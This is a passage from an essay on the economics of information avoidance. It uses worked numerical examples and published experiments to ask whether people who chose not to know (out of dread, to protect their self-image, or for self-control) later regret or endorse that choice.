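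A third experiment in *Fantasy and Dread* used a fictional disease. Some participants delayed testing longer when the disease was more severe, as the dread model implies, while others behaved like ordinary expected utility maximisers. Overall, testing differed very little between the severe and milder versions. Participants found the severe version much more frightening, rating it 6.1 on a seven-point scale against 4.4 for the milder one, but 15% chose never to test for it, compared with 16% for the milder one.

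Evidence from real diseases broadly supports Kőszegi's prediction about treatment. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 564,497 people and estimated that 24% avoid information about diabetes, 29% about cancer, 32% about HIV, 40% about Huntington's disease and 41% about Alzheimer's disease. The estimates are highest for the diseases that treatment helps least. But they are rough, and the one for Alzheimer's disease rests on three studies and has a confidence interval of 2% to 81%.

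Offer and colleagues also found that anxiety predicted avoidance only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.36 for perceived stigma. This is weak evidence against the dread explanation, because anxiety can push people either way. If Ruth's doubt scored −4 instead of −3, she would take the test, because its average of −3.5 would be an improvement. She refuses only because a bad result would add so much to the dread she already feels. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to measure how much worse people expect to feel after a bad result than they already feel while in doubt.

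### Can these models explain when people look?

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, argued that models of anticipatory feelings cannot explain some behaviour that seems to come from dread. Their example is a patient who wants accurate tests when he is fairly sure he is healthy and avoids them when he is fairly sure he is ill. They proved that, in these models, people who rank full information above every alternative when they are nearly certain of one answer must rank it that way whatever they believe beforehand. The same is true if they rank it below every alternative, so in this sense a dislike of full information cannot depend on a person's prior odds.

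Ruth's numbers help show why. Suppose her chance of being a carrier were only 10%, and she lost 1.5 points to worry that was out of proportion to the risk. With a full test she would lose 0.1 × 7, or 0.7 points on average, so she would take it, even though she refuses it at even odds. This looks like the reversal that Eliaz and Spiegler rule out, but she would like a vaguer test even better. If that test cleared her completely 80% of the time and otherwise left her at even odds, she would lose only 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 points on average. Because she prefers doubt to a full test at even odds, she can't think a full test is the best option at 10%.

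The objection is therefore narrower than it first seems. Dread can still explain why someone takes a test when her odds are good and refuses it when they are worse, as long as she would prefer a vaguer test to the full one when her odds are good. Eliaz and Spiegler also accept that these models can explain a plain aversion to information. They note that this problem did not come up for Kőszegi because he studied patients with fixed prior beliefs. The regret pattern above also concerns one woman with one set of odds, so their proof doesn't apply to it.

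For the reversals that remain unexplained, Eliaz and Spiegler consider three remedies. One is to give up expected utility, but they doubt that anyone could justify a particular replacement. Another is to let feelings depend on a person's earlier beliefs as well as her current ones. They object that no choice could show how the same belief feels to people who started from different odds. The third, which they prefer, is to drop the assumption that people update by Bayes' rule. Ruth might then also hold on to a belief that the evidence doesn't support, which is self-deception rather than simple dread.

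The second remedy would change what we should expect people to regret. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019) uses a model of this kind, in which people react to changes in their beliefs. If Ruth feared only the shock of bad news, refusing the test would only have postponed that shock until her diagnosis at fifty-five. Unless she valued the delay itself, she would then regret her refusal even if she counted all her past feelings, because she would have had the same shock and lost the chance to plan. She could endorse her refusal only if it had spared her years of dread.

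Eliaz and Spiegler also proved that two people who dread opposite answers can make the same choices about information. In their example, a patient may have either of two conditions, one allowing a longer life and the other a better one. An observer who saw only which tests he took could not tell which condition he feared more.

His later regret could help, although Eliaz and Spiegler do not discuss it. Suppose two such patients are each equally likely to have either condition. Each would score −7 if he knew he had the condition he feared, 0 if he knew he had the other, and −3 if he remained in doubt. Both decline the test, as Ruth did, because doubt scores half a point better than the average result of testing. Later, both turn out to have the condition with the shorter, better life. If past feelings count, the patient who feared that condition endorses his refusal by 4 points, and the patient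 who feared the other one regrets it by 3.

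## What regret follows if people avoid information to protect their self-image?

People who avoid information to protect their self-image should be glad they did if the news turns out to be bad, and regret it if the news turns out to be good. The same should be true of people who avoid information out of dread, if past feelings count toward regret. But Ruth's calm from not knowing ended with her diagnosis, whereas someone who acted in ignorance can still say "I didn't know" long after the truth comes out.

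### Judging yourself by what you do

This explanation assumes that people don't fully know their own characters and have to infer them from their behaviour. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec built that idea into an economic model that divides a person into a chooser, who knows how much she cares about others, and an inner observer, who sees only what she does. An action therefore has its ordinary consequences and also raises or lowers the chooser's opinion of herself. Prelec and Danica Mijović-Prelec later used the same divided self to model self-deception.

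The observer can also be the same person later in life, who no longer remembers why she acted as she did. Grossman and van der Weele (2013) mention this reading in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, and it matters here because we would ask the older person about regret. At fifty-five, Ruth may remember declining the test, but not whether she was afraid of the illness or of having to tell her brother about it. She then has to guess her motive from the refusal, as we do.

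### Why chosen ignorance still works as an excuse

Suppose a man named Martin is choosing between a cheap chicken and a free-range one. There is a 90% chance that the cheap one comes from a farm where the birds suffer, and he could find out by scanning a code on the packet. In the model of Grossman and van der Weele, his utility is:

a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ]

The first part covers the purchase. The variable a is 1 if he buys the free-range chicken and 0 if he buys the cheap one. The free-range chicken costs c extra. W is the good he does by paying the extra, which is w if the cheap chicken comes from a bad farm and 0 if it doesn't. The variable θ is how much he cares about doing that good, from 0 to 1.

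The second part covers the information. I is 1 if he scans the code and 0 if he doesn't, and k is the inconvenience of scanning. The last part is his self-image. E[θ] is the observer's estimate of θ, given what Martin bought and what he knew when he bought it, and μ is how much that estimate matters to him. In the model, μ is smaller than c, so nobody would buy the free-range chicken only to improve his self-image.

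The observer knows that Martin could have scanned the code, but his ignorance still partly excuses him, because some people who don't scan are moderately kind. A man who knows the birds suffered and buys the cheap chicken anyway looks completely selfish.

A numerical example can illustrate this, though the numbers are not Grossman and van der Weele's. Suppose θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, everyone cares about their self-image, and scanning is free. Let c = 1, w = 2 and μ = 0.8. People with θ below some cut-off buy the cheap chicken without scanning. People above it scan, and buy the free-range chicken if they learn that the birds suffered.

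Wherever the cut-off falls, the average θ of the people above it is 0.5 higher than that of the people below it. Scanning therefore improves a person's self-image by 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. But 90% of the time it also leads him to buy the free-range chicken, which costs him 1 and is worth only 2θ to him. The gain and the loss balance when:

0.9 × (1 − 2θ) = 0.4

This puts the cut-off at about 0.28. People who don't scan have an average θ of 0.14, and people who do have an average of 0.64. Multiplying these averages by 0.8 gives self-image scores of 0.11 and 0.51. Someone who scanned, learned that the birds suffered and still bought the cheap chicken would score 0, but nobody in this example does this.

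Martin's θ is 0.25, just below the cut-off. His utility in each case is:

| | The birds suffered | The birds were fine |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't scan | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| He scans | 0.01 | 0.51 |

On average, scanning would give him 0.06, so he prefers not to know. If he learned that the birds suffered, he would have to either buy a chicken he doesn't think is worth the price or think of himself as heartless. He would buy it, which gives him 0.5 − 1 + 0.51, or 0.01.

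The example requires the chance of bad news to be at least 80%. Below that, some people would scan in the hope of good news and buy the cheap chicken whatever they found, so the population would no longer divide into just two groups. The model can still produce ignorance at 50%, the chance used in most experiments, if people differ less in how much they care.

### What Martin would think afterwards

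Grossman and van der Weele do not derive any predictions about regret, but we can derive some from the table. Suppose a newspaper later investigates the farm. If the birds suffered, scanning would have given Martin 0.01 instead of 0.11, so he endorses his ignorance by 0.10. If the birds were fine, scanning would have let him buy the cheap chicken with a clear conscience and given him 0.51, so he regrets his ignorance by 0.40.

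Reading the newspaper later doesn't change his view of his own character, because the observer judges him by what he knew in the shop. Bad news doesn't count against him because he didn't know it then, and good news doesn't help because he still didn't check.

He might later stop caring what the choice said about him and count only the money and the birds, each at the value he gave it at the time. After bad news, scanning would then have lost him half a point, because he would have paid 1 for something worth 0.5 to him. After good news, it would have made no difference. With negative numbers again meaning endorsement:

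| | No news yet | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-image counts | −0.05 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Only results count | −0.45 | 0 | −0.50 |

Ruth's table for dread had a regret of 3 in the bottom right corner, where Martin has an endorsement. This difference mostly reflects who bears the harm, so it is not a reliable way to tell the two motives apart. The test would have helped Ruth plan her own life, while scanning would have helped the chickens at Martin's expense. If Ruth had declined the test to avoid choosing between telling her brother and despising herself for keeping quiet, she would still have lost the chance to plan. After her diagnosis, she might be glad she avoided that choice and still regret her refusal overall.

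A small change in Martin's values would also end his endorsement. Suppose he comes to care more about animals and judges his old choice by his new values, while scoring his self-image as before. His regret after bad news is then 2θ − 0.6, so he would wish he had known once θ rose from 0.25, its value in the shop, to above 0.30. If he came to care fully, with θ at 1, his regret would be 1.4. As with Parfit's change of mind, that regret would reflect his current values and be very weak evidence of why he didn't scan.

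Ignorance could also stop working as an excuse. The model has a second equilibrium in which the observer thinks so badly of people who don't look that everyone who cares about their self-image looks, as long as looking costs little. If Martin moved from the first equilibrium to the second and judged himself by its standard, his ignorance might score 0 instead of 0.11. He would then regret not looking even after bad news, though only by 0.01.

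Some evidence suggests that people's willingness to stay ignorant depends on what others do. Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, told participants that 10%, 30% or 70% of people in a similar experiment had avoided the information. Participants were more likely to look when they heard that most others had looked. The effect was concentrated among those who had expected avoidance to be common and then heard that the figure was only 10%. The experiment did not measure regret, but it suggests that an excuse people accept in one group may not be accepted in another.

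How long Martin's gain lasts also depends on why he values his self-image. In *Identity as Self-Image*, a review of the economics of the subject, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) list several possible reasons. People may enjoy thinking well of themselves for its own sake, or look forward to the benefits of having a good character. Self-confidence may also help them persevere or convince others of their qualities. If Martin simply enjoys thinking of himself as kind, he may still have that pleasure when the newspaper reaches him. If he wanted the confidence to get through one difficult year, the benefit will be in the past, and he may discount it as Ruth discounted her old dread.

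### "I would have paid if I had known"

After bad news, Martin may say, correctly, that he would have bought the free-range chicken if he had known. Once someone knows that the birds suffered, paying gives them 2θ − 1 + 0.51 and not paying gives them 0, so they pay if θ is above about 0.24. Avoiders with θ between 0.24 and 0.28 can therefore truthfully say the same. They make up only 12% of the avoiders in the example, and the other 88% would have bought the cheap chicken anyway.

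Everyone in the 12% is also glad not to have known. They would have done the right thing and paid, but mainly because they would have thought badly of themselves otherwise, and not knowing saved them the money. So someone who would have paid doesn't necessarily wish they had known.

The other 88% may be sincere when they say it. An observer who sees only that a man didn't scan cannot tell whether his θ was 0.10 or 0.25. If the older Martin knows only that he didn't scan, he can't tell either. *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), the published version of Grossman and van der Weele's paper, describes ignorance as preserving the idea that the person would have acted virtuously with full information. Ignorance can preserve this idea equally well for people who would not have.

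In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Epperson and Gerster (2026) combined a laboratory experiment with data from university canteens and found that not knowing about farming practices led people to eat more meat from intensive farms. People who preferred to avoid evidence about these practices responded to it particularly strongly, but the effect disappeared within two weeks.

Martin's example would not lead us to expect this strong response, because in the example everyone who scans would pay after bad news, but few of the avoiders would. Perhaps people who are happy to read about farming have already changed what they eat. An avoider who says "I would have stopped buying it" might have stopped for a week but not for a year. This makes a large difference to his later regret, because if he had stopped only briefly, he would have given up a few meals and helped the animals very little.

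### More ignorance than selfishness

The main evidence for self-signalling comes from a money-sharing experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). In it, 44% of choosers stayed ignorant of how their choice would affect the other player, yet only 26% of a separate, fully informed group took the larger sum when it hurt the other player.

If people cared only about who got what, at most 26% should have stayed ignorant. The rest would have given up money to help the other player, so they had a reason to check whether doing so would help. The other player never learned whether they had looked, so people could not have stayed ignorant to look better to that player.

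Martin's example cannot explain this gap. If everyone in it knew that the birds had suffered, 30% would buy the cheap chicken, slightly more than the 28% who avoid finding out when they have the choice. To explain the gap, Grossman and van der Weele add some people who care only about money and not about their self-image. When everyone is informed, these people always take the larger sum, and others share to avoid seeming like them. When people can choose whether to look at the information, some of the selfish people look because they are curious. Looking is then weaker evidence of a good character, so fewer of the others look.

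Grossman and van der Weele also tested whether people would pay not to know. In their version of the game, choosers could get €10 or €6, and the other player €6 or €1. When staying ignorant cost €0.50, 12% still paid, although the sample was so small that the true share could plausibly be from 4% to 28%. In another group, where information was free, 11 people chose not to look. Three of them said they wanted to avoid a "bad conscience", and two "having to be nice".

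Those answers could also reflect guilt rather than concern for self-image. Grossman and van der Weele point out that people would avoid information if guilt rose faster than the probability of having hurt someone, so that certain harm felt more than twice as bad as a 50% chance of it. If the truth comes out later, a person who feared guilt will feel it after all, so ignorance only postponed it. She has much less reason to endorse not looking than Martin does, because he still has his excuse after learning the truth.

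### Wanting to know afterwards

Another experiment by Grossman and van der Weele comes closer to showing what people want after they have made a choice. They repeated the original game and let 39 choosers look before deciding, and 54% stayed ignorant. Choosers in another group had to say what they would do in each of the two possible cases, and could look after committing. Only 26% of this group stayed ignorant.

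If people wanted information only to make better decisions, the first group should have looked more often than the second, because only the first group could use what they learned. Self-signalling can explain why the second group looked more. Someone who has just written down that she would take $6 even if it cost the other player $4 has already shown herself what she is like, so ignorance no longer protects her self-image. But self-signalling predicts this result only if most people who have nothing to lose by looking are curious enough to look.

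The result is also some evidence against guilt as the reason people avoid information. Of the 17 people in the second group who took the larger sum in both cases, only 29% stayed ignorant. The rest chose to find out whether they had hurt the other player, which we wouldn't expect if they dreaded knowing. Many people seem willing to learn what their choice did to someone else when knowing can no longer make them feel they should choose differently.

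The experiment doesn't show that avoiders later wish they had looked. Someone can want to know now and still be glad not to have known earlier, and the model implies that Martin would feel both after bad news. The chance to look afterwards also came only a few moments later, and nobody asked participants whether they regretted anything. Those who looked afterwards hadn't used ignorance as an excuse for their choices. They had already said what they would do in each case, whereas an avoider who learns the truth years later may still not know what they would have done.

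The groups were small too. In the second group, 54% said they would take the larger sum when it hurt the other player, compared with 35% of the 26 people who knew from the start that it would. The difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that people think differently when they plan for two possible cases than when they face a single real case.

### How much avoidance is about self-image?

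Researchers have repeated the basic experiment many times. In a meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, Vu and colleagues found that 40% avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed. But results vary widely. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports ignorance rates from 16% to 73% across 14 of the studies in that meta-analysis, with a median of 44%. It also cites studies in Norway and studies of charitable donations that found no effect.

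Vu and colleagues consider the evidence consistent with people seeking excuses to be selfish while keeping a good self-image. According to tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, Vu and colleagues' reason is that people who stay ignorant choose selfishly more often. But an ignorant person knows only that one option pays her more, so she has no reason to choose the other. She would take the larger sum even if she was ignorant only because she hadn't been paying attention.

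In the control condition of Exley and Kessler's *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, the chooser's payment went to a third person, so nobody needed an excuse for being selfish. If people avoided information only to protect their self-image, avoidance should have disappeared in this condition. In the first of the six studies, avoidance fell only from 67% to about 54%, so self-image accounted for roughly 19% of it. Across all six studies, that share ranged from 14% to 34%.

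People might pay less attention when their own money is not at stake, so Exley and Kessler ran another version in which the chooser received both payments. Avoidance was 55%, almost the same as the 56% they found when both payments went to strangers.

Much of the remaining avoidance seems to depend on how the screen works. In the usual design, people can skip the information simply by making their choice. When Exley and Kessler made people decide first whether to look, avoidance in the ordinary game fell from 65% to 21%. Grossman and Hua suggest that ignorance is a weaker excuse when a person has to choose it actively, so self-image could still explain the drop. It may explain part of it, but a similar change cut avoidance from 45% to 20% among people who had nothing to excuse because both payments went to strangers.

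The experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues followed the same people through several kinds of decision. Rates of ignorance were 22.5% when they divided money between themselves and a charity, 20.4% when they divided it between two charities, and 13.5% when the choice involved no trade-off. These averages suggest that self-image could explain little of the avoidance, but individual patterns suggest it could explain more. About 41% of the decisions to stay ignorant when the chooser's own money was at stake came from people who looked at the information in both of the other situations.

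Of those people, 52% were generous when they had the information and selfish when they could avoid it, as the excuse theory implies. Another 43% were selfish either way. They may also have been protecting their self-image, since Martin's example implies that most avoiders would have been selfish even with the information. It is hard to be more precise because each participant made only one decision of each kind and some people probably chose carelessly.

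If most avoiders in these experiments weren't seeking an excuse, most of them shouldn't share Martin's regrets. Suppose a woman with a θ of 0.8 plays a game with Martin's costs and benefits, but with a 50% chance of harm, and misses the button because she isn't paying attention. She takes the larger sum, since giving it up would cost her 1 and do good worth only 0.8 to her on average. If she later learns that she hurt someone, her regret at not looking is 0.6, because she would have given up the larger sum to prevent the harm. If she learns that she did no harm, she has nothing to regret. These figures leave out her self-image and come from the same arithmetic as Martin's, not from any experiment.

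After bad news, someone who was seeking an excuse should be glad she didn't look, while someone who cared but wasn't paying attention should be sorry. People who avoid information because they hate making trade-offs are harder to identify, because they should also be glad that ignorance spared them a painful decision. To distinguish them from people seeking an excuse, we would have to ask those who got good news. The excuse-seekers should regret missing a chance to think well of themselves without giving anything up, while the people who hate trade-offs would have lost nothing by not looking.

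## What regret follows if ignorance is a way to steer later behaviour?

Researchers use the term "strategic ignorance" for several kinds of information avoidance that should lead to different regrets. A young woman who turns down a test because a reassuring result would tempt her to start smoking will usually be glad that she held herself back. A diner who leaves a calorie count unread so that he can enjoy his dessert with less guilt will usually be sorry if the dessert turns out to be bad for him. If a manager avoids asking why a supplier is so cheap so that nobody can blame her for the answer, whether she regrets it will depend mainly on whether anyone finds out that she chose not to ask.

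### Ignorance as self-control

Carrillo and Mariotti model a person deciding whether to consume something that may harm her later. She doesn't know how harmful it is, but she can find out bit by bit, for free. Her preferences shift over time, as they do under present bias, and she can't bind her later selves to a plan for what they consume or learn. Carrillo and Mariotti show that she may stop learning before she knows the truth, because her later selves could misuse it.

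Elena's example shows how this can happen and what she might think afterwards. The numbers and conclusions about regret are not Carrillo and Mariotti's. Elena is twenty and has never smoked. Smoking would give her 3 points of pleasure now and might cause 10 points of harm late in life. A free genetic test would tell her whether her risk of that harm is 10%, 50% or 90%. She thinks the chances of these results are 10%, 40% and 50% respectively, which makes her average risk 66%.

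When Elena plans ahead, she gives the pleasure and the harm their full weight, so she wants to smoke only if her risk is below 30%. But when somebody offers her a cigarette, she counts the future harm at half its value, so she smokes if her risk is below 60%. Without the test, she puts her risk at 66%, so she never smokes.

With the test, she would smoke if her risk was 10%, and her planning self would approve, because 3 points of pleasure outweigh 1 point of expected harm. She would also smoke if her risk was 50%, but her planning self would object, because the expected harm is then 5 points. At 90% she would abstain. To her planning self, looking is therefore worth:

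0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.6

She declines the test because it is four times as likely to tempt her into a bad decision as to allow her a good one.

Suppose that when she is fifty, a doctor runs the same test for another reason and tells her what her risk was. Her regret depends on the result and on how she judges, with negative numbers again meaning endorsement:

| | No news yet | Risk was 10% | Risk was 50% | Risk was 90% |
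|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging as her planning self | −0.6 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Judging as her tempted self | 0.45 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counting only later harm | −2.1 | −1 | −5 | 0 |

A risk of either 10% or 50% is better than the 66% she expected. Yet if she judges as her planning self, she regrets refusing the test if her risk was 10%, because she missed a pleasure worth having, but endorses refusing it if her risk was 50%. If her risk was 90%, the test would have made no difference.

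At fifty, Elena is unlikely to judge as her tempted self did, because that self gave extra weight to pleasure within reach and the cigarettes she refused at twenty are now thirty years in the past. If she has a strong bias towards the future, she may ignore the lost pleasure and count only the harm, as in the last row. She then endorses her refusal even more strongly. Ignoring past feelings had the opposite effect under dread, because Ruth gained some calm early and suffered for it later, whereas Elena gave up pleasure early and benefited later.

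Someone who avoids information to steer her later behaviour is glad she didn't look if she would have responded badly to the news, whether the news was good or bad. In the first example of present bias, Ruth declined her test because she expected to overspend after a bad result. If she is later diagnosed, she is glad by 10 points that she refused, because taking the test would have left her with 20 points instead of 30. If she had refused out of dread and counted only lasting results, the same diagnosis would have made her regret refusing by 30 points.

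Both women have to remember how weak they were, though. If Elena has forgotten how tempting cigarettes used to be, she may assume that she would have abstained at a 50% risk anyway. The test then seems harmless to her, and useful if her risk was 10%, so she finds only reasons to regret refusing it. People who have gained self-control with age could easily make this mistake.

### Why every self can be better off

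Carrillo and Mariotti also prove that all of a person's selves are better off in the equilibria where the person stays partly ignorant than in the one where they learn everything. Elena's tempted self would gain 0.45 points from looking, but this doesn't contradict the result, because that self faces only one decision and has no later selves to worry about.

Suppose instead that Elena faces the same choice every year, with no known final year. Each year's self is tempted by that year's cigarettes but wants future selves to abstain. If she looks this year, she gains 0.45 points from this year's decision. She also loses 0.6 in every later year, but counts each loss as 0.3 because it lies in the future. Two later years are enough to outweigh the gain, so every year's self prefers that none of them looks.

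This works only if she trusts her later selves to refuse the test too. If she expects next year's self to take it anyway, refusing it now gives her no protection and loses her 0.45 points, so she might as well take it. She can therefore end up learning everything even though every self would have preferred ignorance. If someone tells her at thirty that her risk is 50%, she will start smoking and may wish she had not been told.

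### Staying motivated

Ignorance can also keep people working. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, apply Carrillo and Mariotti's idea to people who don't know how able they are. In their model, effort brings disutility c now, and success brings a reward V later. The probability of success, θ, depends on ability. If we ignore ordinary discounting, a person planning ahead wants to make the effort if θV is greater than c. When the time comes, present bias makes her multiply the future reward by β, which is less than 1, so she makes the effort only if βθV is greater than c.

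Information helps people whose θ is below c/V, because it stops them from wasting effort. It hurts people whose θ is between c/V and c/(βV), because they give up on something worth attempting. Refusing information makes sense when the expected loss from giving up too easily exceeds the expected gain from avoiding wasted effort.

Elena's numbers fit this model too. Suppose a student's chance of passing an exam is 10%, 50% or 90%, with the same odds as before. Studying loses her 3 points now and passing gains her 10 later, but when it is time to study she counts those 10 as 5. If she doesn't know her chance, she estimates it at 66% and studies. If she learned it was 50%, she would give up.

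The student's planning self has regrets of the same sizes as Elena's, but for her a low number is bad news. If her chance was 10%, she regrets her ignorance by 2, because she studied for almost nothing. If it was 50%, she endorses her ignorance by 2. If it was 90%, she does neither, because she would have studied anyway. So although the two had the same motive, Elena is most glad she didn't look when the news turns out to be moderately good, and the student when it turns out to be moderately bad.

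The exam result may hide this pattern. If the student had a 50% chance of passing, not knowing left her 7 points better off if she passed and 3 points worse off if she failed. Judging only by the result could therefore make her regret a good decision.

Bénabou and Tirole's model also helps identify people whose refusal needs another explanation. A student who already thinks her chance is below 60% will give up unless she hears something encouraging, so information can only help her motivation. Bénabou and Tirole expect such students to seek feedback eagerly. They also prove that if someone refuses information to protect her confidence, anyone who started with more confidence will refuse it too, as long as there is no penalty for staying ignorant. If a student was sure she would fail and still refused to see her practice score, she was probably not trying to protect her motivation.

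Some people even sabotage their own performance to avoid learning about their ability, which psychologists call self-handicapping. Bénabou and Tirole mention people who drink alcohol before a task, and experiments in which participants with fragile self-confidence chose to take performance-impairing drugs before an intelligence test. A bad score then reveals little about their ability. In the student's case, losing 1 point to a handicap would reduce her endorsement at 50% from 2 to 1. She would also have something to regret at 90%, where she would have kept studying after taking the test without a handicap.

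### Working without knowing the pay

The pay-rate experiment mentioned earlier is a good test of whether ignorance motivates people. In *More effort with less pay*, Huck, Szech and Wenner (2025) asked people to type strings of 60 random characters backwards for an hour, with a magazine for breaks. The 30 people who chose not to know their pay rate typed an average of 30 strings correctly, compared with 21.3 for the 65 who looked.

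People who avoid such information might simply be harder workers, so Huck and colleagues also tested groups that were given no choice. People who had to work without knowing their rate typed 28.0 strings, compared with 23.4 for people who had to find out. Ignorance itself therefore seems to have increased effort.

But it may not have done so by preventing a loss of motivation, as in the student's example. Another group earned a fixed €0.55 per string, the average of the two possible rates, and typed 24.7 strings. People who didn't know their rate should have typed about as many if they were simply working for the average, but they typed 28.8 across the chosen and forced versions. Huck and colleagues think it more likely that ignorance let people believe they were probably on the high rate, which is closer to self-deception than to self-control.

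Of the 30 avoiders, seven said they wanted to stay motivated by not finding out that their rate was low, and eight said they wanted to avoid stress or choking under pressure. Everyone learned the rate at the end of the hour. These two groups should then have felt differently about their choice, though Huck and colleagues do not make this prediction.

Someone who feared choking should be glad she didn't look if the rate was €1 a string, because knowing would have made her nervous. If it was €0.10, she had no reason to be nervous, and not knowing only made her work harder for very little. People who looked and found they were on the low rate typed about 18 strings, so an avoider who typed 30 did 12 extra for about €1.20. Someone who avoided looking to stay motivated might think those strings were worth typing, since she wanted to keep going even if the pay was low. If the rate was €1, she would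 probably have worked hard even if she had looked.

### When ignorance comes from procrastination

Present-biased people can also avoid information that would have helped them. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) describes a person who doesn't know how much self-control she will have. She can find out for free, but it takes time, and she can't do anything else towards her goal in the meantime.

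Their example is someone choosing between a university degree and an apprenticeship. If she knew she lacked self-control, she would start the apprenticeship now, because the early costs of a degree would put her off. Since she doesn't know, she plans to start university next year, and next year she postpones it again. She may never finish any further education. The result requires a form of present bias in which her future selves disagree with one another as well as with her present self.

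Christensen and Murooka point out that this ignorance harms the person by her initial self's standard, whereas in Carrillo and Mariotti's model it helps, so the two should lead to opposite reactions later. Elena refused to look because she knew her weakness, so she should usually endorse her refusal. The would-be student put off looking because she underestimated her own weakness, and once she understands herself, she should wish she had looked years ago. To predict regret or endorsement, we therefore need to know whether someone saw her weakness coming, not just that she is present-biased.

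### Ignorance as permission

People can also use ignorance to give in to temptation. In *Strategic self-ignorance*, people in Stockholm chose between chicken with bulgur and roast beef with glass noodles for lunch. They knew that one meal had 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which. Some were then told, while 93 others could choose between a sheet with the answer and a blank one. Everyone could change their meal before eating, and the researchers estimated how much of it they ate.

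Fifty-four of the 93 took the blank sheet. Among people who had first chosen the 900-calorie meal, those who stayed ignorant ate 798 calories on average, compared with 558 in the group that found out automatically. Hungrier people may have been more likely to avoid the information, so a fairer comparison includes everyone who preferred the larger meal and could choose whether to look, even those who did look. They ate an average of 676 calories, still 118 more than the group that found out automatically.

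In the model behind the experiment, a present-biased diner feels guilty if he eats more than he thinks he should, and ignorance removes some or all of that guilt. If ignorance removed none of it, he would always look at the information. The theory resembles Carrillo and Mariotti's, but here the tempted self refuses the information to escape the planning self's standards.

Suppose Tom is looking at a dessert that would give him 3 points of pleasure. There is a 50% chance that it is very rich, in which case it will later do him 4 points of harm, though he counts that harm as only 2 while he is tempted. He would also feel 2 points of guilt if he ate it knowing that it was rich, but none if he didn't know. Neither these numbers nor the regret they imply comes from the experiment.

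If Tom looked and the dessert was rich, eating it would give him 3 − 2 − 2, or −1, so he would skip it. If it was light, he would eat it and get 3. Looking would therefore give him 1.5 on average. If he didn't look, he would eat the dessert and expect 3 − 1, or 2, so he leaves the calorie count unread.

Later he finds out that the dessert was rich. Once the temptation has passed, he counts the harm in full. Eating the dessert left him with −1, and looking would have left him with 0, so he regrets not looking by 1 point. If he no longer cares about the pleasure, he regrets it by 4 points. He endorses his ignorance, by 1 point, only if he still judges as he did at the table. If the dessert was light, he would have eaten it either way and has nothing to regret.

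Elena and Tom both had a conflict between a planning self and a tempted self, and both refused free information. But if each later judges that choice as the planning self would, Elena is usually glad she refused, while Tom regrets refusing after he gets bad news.

Tom's regret depends on whether the information would have stopped him. If knowing had caused him only half a point of guilt, he would have eaten the rich dessert anyway and enjoyed it less. He would endorse his ignorance by half a point, even with the harm counted in full. Golman and colleagues similarly say that dieters who order dessert may enjoy it more without calorie information. The Stockholm results suggest that information changes how much some people eat, so at least some of the avoiders were in Tom's original position. A few hundred extra calories at one lunch is hardly worth regretting, but the regret would matter more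 for someone who made the same exception every day for twenty years.

It is less clear that present bias caused people to take the blank sheet. The researchers estimated present bias by asking participants to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different dates, and found almost none on average. People with more present bias were more likely to avoid the calorie information, as the model predicts, but this pattern appeared only after the researchers removed five outlying estimates.

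Several of the same researchers later ran a similar experiment with 201 people in Copenhagen. In *Strategic ignorance of health risk*, Nordström, Thunström and colleagues (2020) report that 46% ignored the calorie information, but find no sign that people with present bias or low self-control were more likely to do so. They conclude that people avoided the information so they could persuade themselves that their favourite meal was probably lower in calories. Someone who did this would also have been mistaken about his risk, so his regret may differ from Tom's.

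### Which choice was the mistake?

Kaitlin Woolley and Jane Risen found that people also avoid information when they want to protect an intuitive preference. As Woolley explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they asked people to imagine celebrating at a restaurant and wanting a molten chocolate cake. Most people (63%, according to Nordström and colleagues) didn't want to know how many calories it had. When the researchers told them anyway, those who heard 700 calories were more likely to turn the cake down than those who heard 385, even among people who had wanted to avoid the information.

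In another study, Woolley and Risen offered a bet that paid out only if a likeable college student did badly in a class. Participants couldn't lose money, but most didn't want to profit from someone's failure. They could find out how much the bet would pay, from nothing to $25. Half could accept or refuse the bet, while the researchers assigned it to the rest. People with a choice avoided learning the amount more often. They seem to have been afraid that a large sum would change their minds, since having a choice should have made little difference if the amount was only unpleasant to think about.

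Suppose one of them refuses the bet without looking and later learns that it would have paid $25. If she thinks it is wrong to profit from the student's failure, she should be glad she avoided the temptation. If she now thinks she was squeamish, since her bet couldn't affect the student's grade, she should wish she had looked. If the bet would have paid only $1, she would have refused it even if she had looked, so her ignorance made no difference.

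We can't attribute either judgement to the planning self, because her conflict was between feeling and calculation, not between now and later. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *When Should You Choose to Be Ignorant?* (2026), Risen says that people who avoid information they would have used seem to be making a mistake somewhere, but that she doesn't know where. The mistake might be avoiding the calorie count or letting it spoil a birthday cake.

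This uncertainty also applies to Tom. He may later endorse not looking because he thinks he was right to enjoy himself on a special occasion, or regret it because he thinks he was fooling himself, but his motive at the table was the same either way. His later opinion shows which side of the conflict he now agrees with. We can infer his motive from it only if we also know which side led him to refuse the information.

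### Ignorance aimed at other people

Not knowing something can also change how other people behave. Golman and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling for the idea that ignorance can be a useful commitment device. For example, a night clerk might refuse to learn the combination of the hotel safe. A robber who knows this has no reason to threaten her, since she couldn't open it.

The clerk's ignorance protects her only if the robber believes she doesn't know the combination. If he believes a sign saying staff can't open the safe and leaves, she should be glad she never learned it. If he doesn't believe the sign, she may badly wish she had. She is equally ignorant in both cases, and her regret depends on what the robber believes.

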